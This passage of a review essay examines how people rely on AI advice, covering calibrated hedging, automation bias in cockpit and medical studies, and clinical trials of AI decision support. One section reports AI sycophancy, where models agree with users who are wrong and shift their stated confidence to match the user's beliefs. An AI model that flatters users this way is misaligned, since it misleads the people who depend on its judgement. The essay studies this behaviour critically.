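To test whether hedging could close the gap, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "not sure" where the probability was low. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The wording has to match the probability, because users would still not know which answers to doubt if a model hedged every answer or if every page carried the same warning that AI can make mistakes. Developers could also show the internal probability directly, as a number or, for physicians, as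 a colour code.

In this experiment, matching the model's wording to its internal probability helped participants tell which answers were doubtful, but did not make their own answers more accurate. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. An analyst who can go back to the manifest is in a much better position, so the experiment probably understates how much accurate hedging could help at work.

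### Agreement without evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. The user's message is part of the context, so any opinion in it can affect the answer. A model may report different findings from the same manifest if the user asks "These look like centrifuge parts, don't they?" instead of "What is this ship carrying?" Reinforcement learning from human feedback can strengthen the tendency, according to research by Sharma and colleagues cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The paper adds that sycophantic models adjust their confidence to fit the user's beliefs.

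To see why agreement can mislead, let *u* be the user's initial chance of being right, *r* the chance that the model agrees when the user is right, and *w* the chance that it agrees when the user is wrong. After the model agrees, the chance that the user is right is

*ur* / (*ur* + (1 − *u*)*w*).

Suppose an analyst is 70% sure of something. A fairly independent adviser might agree 90% of the time when the analyst is right and 30% of the time when the analyst is wrong, so its agreement should raise the analyst's confidence to about 88%. A sycophantic model might agree 95% of the time when the analyst is right and 90% of the time when the analyst is wrong, so its agreement should raise the analyst's confidence only to about 71%. If a model is equally likely to agree whether the analyst is right or wrong, its agreement should not change the analyst's confidence at all. The two advisers' answers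 can look identical on the screen, so an analyst who mistakes the sycophantic model for an independent adviser will be 88% sure when only 71% is justified.

*China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, South China Morning Post) describes a June 2026 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, that called sycophancy a "severe threat". The article warned that sycophancy could confirm choices commanders had already made, hide alternatives and lead to miscalculation and collateral damage. The mechanism is plausible, though a newspaper commentary isn't evidence that this has happened. The more senior the person asking, the fewer colleagues may be willing to correct a flattering answer.

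### Judging one's own work afterwards

AI help can improve people's work without making them better at judging it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Those in the AI groups had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many they had got right. Participants in the second study could earn a bonus for accurate estimates.

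| Group | Real score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised scores by more than three points, and people's estimates of their own scores rose by about as much. In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores just as badly, so that study doesn't show that ChatGPT made self-assessment worse. The main evidence that it did comes from the first study, where a statistical model showed more overestimation with ChatGPT than in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without it. That comparison is weaker because the two groups took part in separate studies. The safest reading is that AI help improves people's performance without reducing their overconfidence.

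Few participants seem to have used ChatGPT critically. In the first study, Fernandes and colleagues classed 59% as relying on it heavily, typically by copying in the question and accepting the answer. Average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Participants scored 13.0 on average, slightly below the 13.65 ChatGPT scored alone, so their judgement did not improve on the tool's.

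The reported link between AI knowledge and overconfidence has received more attention than it deserves. In Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, one of the researchers says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". In the paper, people who reported more technical understanding of AI did overestimate their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant link with overestimation. Participants also rated their own AI knowledge, so those who think highly of themselves may have overrated both their knowledge and their scores. The study gives no good reason to think that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, but it also gives no sign that technical knowledge protects them.

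*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests why self-assessment is hard with AI. People normally judge their ability partly by the quality of what they produce. With a chatbot, a beginner can produce something that looks like an expert's work, so its quality is a poor guide to how well the beginner understands it.

People also misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use it for 33% of a set of tasks, but people used it for 47%. On easy versions of the tasks, such as simple addition, the figures were 20% and 38%. The study found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. Operators who say they use the chatbot only when they need it may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

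### Short tasks and lay participants

Most of these experiments differ greatly from professional decision support. The participants were mainly members of the public recruited online, and they spent at most a few minutes on each question. Wrong answers harmed nobody, and the chatbots were older than today's. Professionals with subject knowledge, access to the sources and responsibility for the result might check more and judge better. But they may also be busier, and long experience with a usually reliable tool could make them check less, a problem that research on automation bias has studied in detail.

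Experiments also tend to use advice that is wrong unusually often, because researchers need enough errors to study. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, fixed the AI's accuracy at 60% on its law school questions. People may behave differently with a tool that is right 98% of the time. They would have more reason to trust it, but far fewer chances to learn what its errors look like.

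In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to real work. They asked 21 clinicians and trainees to decide whether children in real, anonymised case records needed an autism evaluation. Each person judged four cases, two of them with help from a text classifier (not a chatbot) that labels relevant behaviours and suggests a diagnosis. On a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), average confidence was 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it, but accuracy was no higher with it. Leroy and colleagues call the rise in confidence significant in their discussion, but the *p*-value was 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

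Confidence averaged 1.40 when the software's suggestion was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. If larger studies found the same pattern, a colleague could not use a clinician's confidence to tell which decisions involved a wrong suggestion. But only ten decisions in this study did, too few to determine whether professionals judge AI advice better than the public does.

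## Automation bias: definition, causes and whether it is irrational

Airline pilots worked with usually reliable computers long before chatbots existed, and much of the early research on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines the term as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "if the computer reports a fire, there is a fire".

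A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the computer reports a fire. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, such as a pilot overlooking falling oil pressure because no alert appeared. People can make both errors with language models. The analyst who sent out the false finding about the Chinese ship made a commission error, and a doctor who misses a drug allergy because a generated summary left it out makes an omission error.

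A wrong decision that follows a computer's advice counts as automation bias only if the advice replaced the person's own search for evidence. If a pilot checks every instrument and they all wrongly indicate a fire, the pilot's mistake isn't automation bias. Experimenters therefore usually give participants a second source that contradicts the bad advice, and see whether they use it.

### Neighbouring terms

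| Term | Meaning | Example in a cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Monitoring a usually reliable system too little to notice when it fails | The pilot rarely looks at the fuel gauges because the computer tracks the fuel |
| Anchoring | A first figure or suggestion pulls the final estimate towards it | The pilot would have estimated 40 minutes of fuel, sees the computer's estimate of 50, and settles on 46 |
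| Trust | An attitude towards the system | The pilot considers the computer dependable, and may or may not check it |
| Loss of skill | An ability fades because the person no longer uses it | The pilot can no longer work out the fuel by hand |

Complacency overlaps with omission errors, and researchers define the boundary differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. By their definition, the doctor who missed the allergy was complacent. Because definitions vary, a study's rate of "automation bias" may or may not include omissions.

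Anchoring has a standard measure, the weight of advice. If *I* is a person's first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

The weight of advice is 0 when the person ignores the advice and 1 when they adopt it completely. For the pilot in the table, it is (46 − 40)/(50 − 40), or 0.6. Moving towards advice is often sensible, so a positive weight is not necessarily a mistake. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, use a stricter measure for automation bias. They count how often someone who answered correctly without help changes to a wrong answer after seeing the system's advice.

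Loss of skill develops more slowly. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner warns of new mistakes by pilots who don't understand what the machine is doing. They might check the instruments carefully and still miss an error.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can weaken the person who is supposed to supervise it. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", mainly monitoring the system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the understanding to diagnose the fault, but automation has taken away the practice that both need. The operator also has to step in when conditions are unusual, and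 so may need more skill than someone who does the whole job by hand.

A company installs an automatic system because the system does the job better than a person, then, ironically, asks a person to judge whether it is doing the job properly. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. An analyst who has always had a chatbot read cargo lists might not know what to look for in a list of pumps and valves.

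### Experiments with simulated flights

Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. In one test, a message falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even after a reminder of five other fire indicators. In interviews, pilots had insisted they would not shut down an engine on such an alert. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so an operator's sincere account of what they checked is weak evidence that they checked it.

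Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results from the experiment that she, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong directions for another six.

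| What the aid did | Events | Average correct, students with the aid | Average correct, students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct directions | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no directions | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave wrong directions | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid was silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid was wrong, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Students with the aid still did better overall, because it added about 11 correct responses and lost about six. They would have done better still if they had used the aid as a reminder and treated the gauges as the authority. (The figures for the two kinds of aid failure are derived from Skitka's error counts and totals.)

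The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of the events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested how steady reliability affects people's ability to notice an automated system's failures. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand, while a program watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The program caught a constant share of faults for some participants, either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between those two levels every ten minutes for others. People with the steady program noticed about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about 80% for people with the changing one. When watching the gauges was their only task, people noticed most of the missed faults and did no worse with the steady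 program.

### An explanation based on attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains complacency and automation bias by how people divide limited attention. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling. How much less depends on the system's reliability and the operator's workload and attitudes. The operator may then miss a failure or follow advice without checking it.

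Reduced attention can reinforce itself. Because the automation is usually right, operators who pay less attention usually see no bad consequences, and they learn that less attention is enough. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. Noticing a failure interrupts the process, and trust then recovers slowly.

Attention can also lapse while someone is looking at the right information. A pilot might look at a normal temperature reading and not notice that it contradicts the fire message. A log of which documents an analyst opened would therefore show whether the analyst looked, but not whether the analyst noticed the contradiction.

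The account explains why bias affects experts and teams as well as novices working alone. But personality, workload and reliability can combine in many ways, so the account can be made to fit most results after the fact. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a more specific explanation, using a computer simulation of simple connected units that reproduces several of the main findings, including the effect of changing reliability. Complacency might therefore come from ordinary learning rather than laziness, though a simulation that behaves like people doesn't prove that people work the same way.

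### What makes people stop checking?

The most obvious cause is that following advice saves effort. To test whether people also prefer computers for their own sake, Skitka ran three further studies that removed the effort of checking the gauges. Across the three, 200 students read about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear reactor in which the computer and the gauges disagreed. They were told how reliable each source was and could choose either. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the three averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, all close to neutral.

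People seem to follow a computer's wrong advice mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. The support for this is indirect, since imagining an emergency is very different from handling one. In the flight experiment, however, students with the aid found the work just as difficult and reported just as much effort as students without it, and they were no better at tracking the target. If the aid saved them effort, they didn't notice or make use of the saving.

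The imagined emergencies also suggest another cause for some commission errors, because people tended to follow whichever source recommended action. In the reactor study, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In earlier experiments, the aid usually recommended an action while the gauges indicated that none was needed, so some of the apparent deference to computers may have been a preference for acting.

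The 1993 experiment provides good support for workload as a cause, since the problem disappeared when people had only one task. But Rosbach and colleagues cite later research that found automation bias in single-task settings too, and suggested that the difficulty of verifying the output may matter independently of workload.

The evidence on shared responsibility is mixed. Students in the flight experiment who agreed more strongly that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. However, they were asked about this afterwards, so those who had relied on the aid may have been explaining their own behaviour.

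A direct test with 144 students found no significant difference between people working alone and in pairs. Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the result applies best to a second reviewer who has other work.

In the same test, telling people that they must verify the aid's directions had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each direction. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but it did not reduce omission errors.

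Holding people accountable does not reliably reduce automation bias either. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, though this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

### Conflicting results on time pressure and expertise

Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. It ought to, because it leaves less time to check. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study that found this effect and another that found the opposite. Their own experiment asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from an image-analysis program. In about 7% of the cases with the program, an expert changed a right answer to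 a wrong one because of bad advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the experts' reliance on the program. A study that counts errors could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that measures their size, even with the same data.

Expertise also does not reliably protect against automation bias. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the program, and research they cite found that less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a system gave a different one. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in one study of pilots, the more experienced were more prone to omission errors.

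These results may be compatible. Knowing the subject helps a person recognise bad advice, while long experience with a reliable tool gives them less reason to look for it. Senior staff often have both kinds of experience, so job title or years of service may predict little about their susceptibility to automation bias.

### When people reject good advice

People can also rely on a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than the model's.

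People also tend to underuse advice when they make numerical estimates. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved, on average, only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate. Moving about halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is honest and independent.

Frequent false alarms can make people slower to respond to real ones. Suppose an engine catches fire on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm detects 99% of fires but also sounds on 1% of flights without one. In a million flights there would be 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms would mean a fire. A pilot who has heard many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one, but might still be too confident that there is no fire when the alarm is silent.

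The same person can therefore show both over-reliance and aversion. Which one occurs probably depends largely on whether the error is visible. A driver who sees a navigation program plot a route through a lake may ignore its next ten good suggestions. If a chatbot puts a false cargo finding in a well-written intelligence report, the error won't reduce trust in the chatbot until someone checks the manifest.

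### Is over-reliance a bias?

Following advice that turns out to be wrong can still have been the best choice at the time. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about the cause and therefore the remedy. If someone has good reasons not to check the advice, training them to be more suspicious may do little.

The rule that a check is worthwhile when *e* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C* makes this objection precise. Suppose a check finds half the errors (*d* = 0.5), following wrong advice does 1,000 units of harm (*H*), and the burden of a check is equivalent to 5 units of harm (*C*). Whether to check then depends on *e*, the chance that the advice is wrong.

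| Chance of error | Expected benefit of a check | Cost of a check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 5 | No |

Checking reduces the expected loss only if the tool's error rate is above 1%. If a developer improves the tool from 98% to 99.5% accuracy, a rational operator stops checking and then follows every error the tool still makes. The expected loss per decision falls from 15 (10 from errors that the check misses and 5 for the check) to 5, whereas it would be 7.5 if the operator kept checking. A researcher who looked only at the remaining errors would still conclude that the operator was biased.

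On this view, some famous results are hard to interpret. The students in Skitka's flight experiment could check very easily by glancing at another part of the screen, but they lost nothing if they made an error. For the pilots who shut down the engine, ignoring a real fire can be far worse than losing one engine of several. That could justify the shutdown if they had no time to look further, but it doesn't explain the cues they falsely remembered.

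*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people should check in a simulated flight. Its results don't fully support either side. The best checking strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, contrary to the simple rule above. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but their monitoring improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

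One good reply to the claim that operators are being rational is that they may not know the tool's error rate, *e*. A hundred correct answers in a row feel reassuring, but a tool with a 3% error rate would produce such a run about 5% of the time. Operators also learn less about errors when they check less. Suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time, and an operator checks one answer in ten and finds half the errors in those. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 will be wrong, and the operator will notice one. An operator who concludes that the error rate is 0.1% will stop checking, although at 2% every answer was worth checking.

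Skitka's students are a counterexample, since they underrated the aid and still followed it. But she had told them to expect failures, and few employers give such warnings with any precision.

The other reply is that *H* often falls on someone other than the operator. If the operator bears only a tenth of the harm, a check at a 2% error rate is worth 1 to the operator instead of 10, and the operator still gives up 5 to make it. Skipping the check is then rational for the operator, even though it is bad for the patient, the defendant or the ship's crew. In a related economic model by Mackowiak, people with limited capacity to process information are unprepared for unlikely events, and under some conditions society would be better off if they thought about such events more carefully.

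"Bias" is the right word when operators check too little by their own standards, for example because they misjudge the error rate or don't take in what they see. When they check too little because someone else would suffer from an error they miss, the main problem is their incentives, which an employer could change by allowing time for checks or rewarding people who find errors. In both cases, operators rely on the system more than the stakes warrant.

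### What language models may change

A cockpit aid displays a short message, while a chatbot can give a page of reasons for a false conclusion. Steyvers and colleagues tested part of this difference and found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not test analysts or doctors reading explanations in their own field.

Language models also lack a fixed pattern of errors. A pilot can learn that one sensor fails in icy weather, but a chatbot may handle a contract well in one conversation and misread it in the next, as Laban and Hayashi's large gaps between best and worst runs suggest. Changing reliability helped keep operators alert in the 1993 flight experiment, but those participants could see the failures on gauges, while a chatbot's misreading may look exactly like its good work. No experiment seems to have tested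 whether changing reliability still helps when the failures are hidden.

Open-ended use may matter most, because the operator decides which tasks to give the system as well as whether to believe it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* tested that choice and found heavy use of AI with no clear saving in time or effort, which counts against a purely rational account. The study measured how often people used AI, so we can't tell from it whether they also missed more errors.

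The time needed for checking also varies. The students could verify a direction in about a second, and the correct answer was always on the screen. A lawyer with a chatbot's summary of 200 pages might need several hours to find out what it omitted. When checking takes that long, skipping it may be reasonable for many individual summaries, and telling the lawyer to be more vigilant would not reduce the time required.

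## Evidence from medicine

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that many radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms (X-rays of the breast), even though they could check each one against the image in front of them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls this result the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had invented the product and chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

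| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Simulating the AI let the researchers choose which cases it would get wrong. But the figures don't transfer directly to a clinic, where a tool that was wrong 30% of the time might soon be abandoned and a mistake could hurt a patient. The table also doesn't include ratings made without a suggestion. Correct suggestions presumably helped some of the radiologists, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

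### Missed cancers and false marks

Software can also lead doctors to make omission errors. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so the study does not show how often the AI misses cancers.

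False AI marks led less experienced readers to rate fewer scans as unremarkable in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of one set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when the AI had wrongly marked something on those scans. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so one unusual reader could change it a lot.

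Bad advice may mislead doctors about as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Physicians with AI training

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of chatbot advice, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half were offered ChatGPT-4o's own recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Everyone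 could use conventional references and was free to ignore the chatbot. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
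|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores ran from −8.3 to −19.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures come from the preprint of the paper, which was later published in the journal *NEJM AI*.

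The averages also include three cases with sound advice, so they understate the gap between the groups in the flawed cases. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points becomes about 23 points in the flawed ones. The effect may have been larger still among physicians who read the wrong recommendations.

The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. It doesn't show that the course was useless because, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT's recommendations, so the 14 points measure the effect of flawed advice compared with sound advice, not the effect of using AI.

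### Does experience protect doctors?

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training). ChatGPT wrote 15 fictional cases with descriptions of the breast images, and two radiologists checked them. Each case had two versions, one with an AI estimate of cancer risk that fitted the case and one with an estimate that was off, typically by about 41 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of every case.

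Residents early in their training chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation barely changed, going from 90.7% to 89.3%.

These ten senior residents resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, perhaps because the tasks were different. The residents read text that already described the findings, and a trained reader could probably see that a low risk estimate didn't fit an alarming description. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous mammogram has to interpret the image first and may be unsure what it shows.

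The early-stage residents had some doubts about the AI's wrong estimates. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong, compared with 5 and 1 for the senior residents. Even when residents assigned the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the AI in choosing the wrong management in 19.4% of cases. A study that recorded only the BI-RADS category would have missed those errors.

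Leroy and colleagues reported an even starker contrast in their autism study, although few decisions involved a wrong suggestion from the software. Trainees were right in none of the four decisions where the software was wrong, compared with 69% of those where it was right. Fully trained clinicians were right in four of six decisions (67%) when the software was wrong and in 56% when it was right. Overall, participants made 24 correct decisions out of 42 with the software and 28 out of 42 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

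In one case, the researchers had failed to delete a sentence in the notes that said the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not have autism, and four of the six people who saw this suggestion gave the wrong answer, as did three of the six who worked without the software. Some people evidently overlook decisive information with or without AI, so a study needs an unaided group to distinguish these oversights from errors caused by the AI.

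### When agreement is not over-reliance

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have reached it independently, because a misleading case can lead to the same error in both. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to distinguish these coincidences from errors in which the AI influenced the doctor.

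Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 consultations, an assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, the assistant generated suggestions, but the doctor never saw them.

When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the rates were 55.8% and 38.8%. Comparing the two groups separates the AI's influence, estimated at about 17 points, from errors the doctors would probably have made anyway. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +36.8 points, which includes no effect.

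The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. For the first diagnosis alone, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. The doctors could not use any other reference, which favours the assistant in this comparison. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the product.

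Rosbach and colleagues compared pathologists' answers with the same pathologists' earlier answers. Their image-analysis program made real errors. Its estimates were very accurate for about half of the 20 images and well off for the rest, yet the pathologists did better on average with it than without it. Experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong one at a rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies.

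This 7% is not directly comparable with the figures from Dratsch's experiment, because the two rates have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided the reversals by all assessments made with AI, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Dratsch's figures cover only mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The 7% may also include some ordinary inconsistency, because an expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same answer.

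### Evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence for AI support comes from image-based screening. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

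MASAI also addresses the concern from the eye-tracking study. If readers often overlooked cancers that the AI had missed, more women screened with AI should have been diagnosed with cancer between screenings. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Still, people using AI may make serious errors on cases chosen because the AI fails on them, yet do as well as or better than people without AI across a whole population.

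Results for diagnosis with language models are more mixed. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also included in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained little from a tool that scored higher than they did, which looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance. Goh and colleagues proposed that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but they did not test these explanations.

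*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain. The researchers had 250 Chinese physicians write treatment plans for difficult lung cancer cases and scored each plan from 0 to 100 by how well it met an expert panel's requirements. The average was 53.4 without help, 61.1 with relevant reference material, and 66.3 with an AI system that used the same knowledge base. The reference material alone provided more than half of the improvement. The AI's own plans scored about 19 points higher than those of physicians who had its help. But plans scored higher for mentioning the required points, and the researchers did not test whether patients would have done better. Several of the researchers also work for the technology company Medlinker.

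### Two trials with real patients

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Some patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and the specialist then read its report, which included possible diagnoses and suggested tests. These consultations averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used the chatbot.

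To check for automation bias, Tao and colleagues tested whether a program could identify from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot. The program did no better than chance. The researchers also compared history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment separately and found no significant differences. They call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot had written.

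The trial does not establish that the chatbot's reports had no influence on the doctors. The doctors read each report on the patient's phone, to prevent them from copying it into their notes. About a quarter to a third of the relevant notes were blank, and the rest agreed with the report more than nine times out of ten. When a report is right, a doctor who follows it and a doctor who thinks independently will write much the same thing, so any influence would be visible only when the report was wrong. The reports contained no planted errors, and the few natural disagreements would have had little effect on the overall comparison. Many of the doctors also said that they valued the chatbot's diagnostic suggestions, so the suggestions probably influenced them at least sometimes.

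*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring harm. The trial involved 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not physicians, at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. ReachMD, a medical news site, reports that 52 officers had a tool called AI Consult in their electronic records and 51 used the same records without it. AI Consult checks the clinician's work for possible errors and intervenes only when it finds one, so the clinician usually forms a view first.

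The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. According to ReachMD, it occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, which was not a significant difference. The quality of decisions and documentation improved. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool than in those without it.

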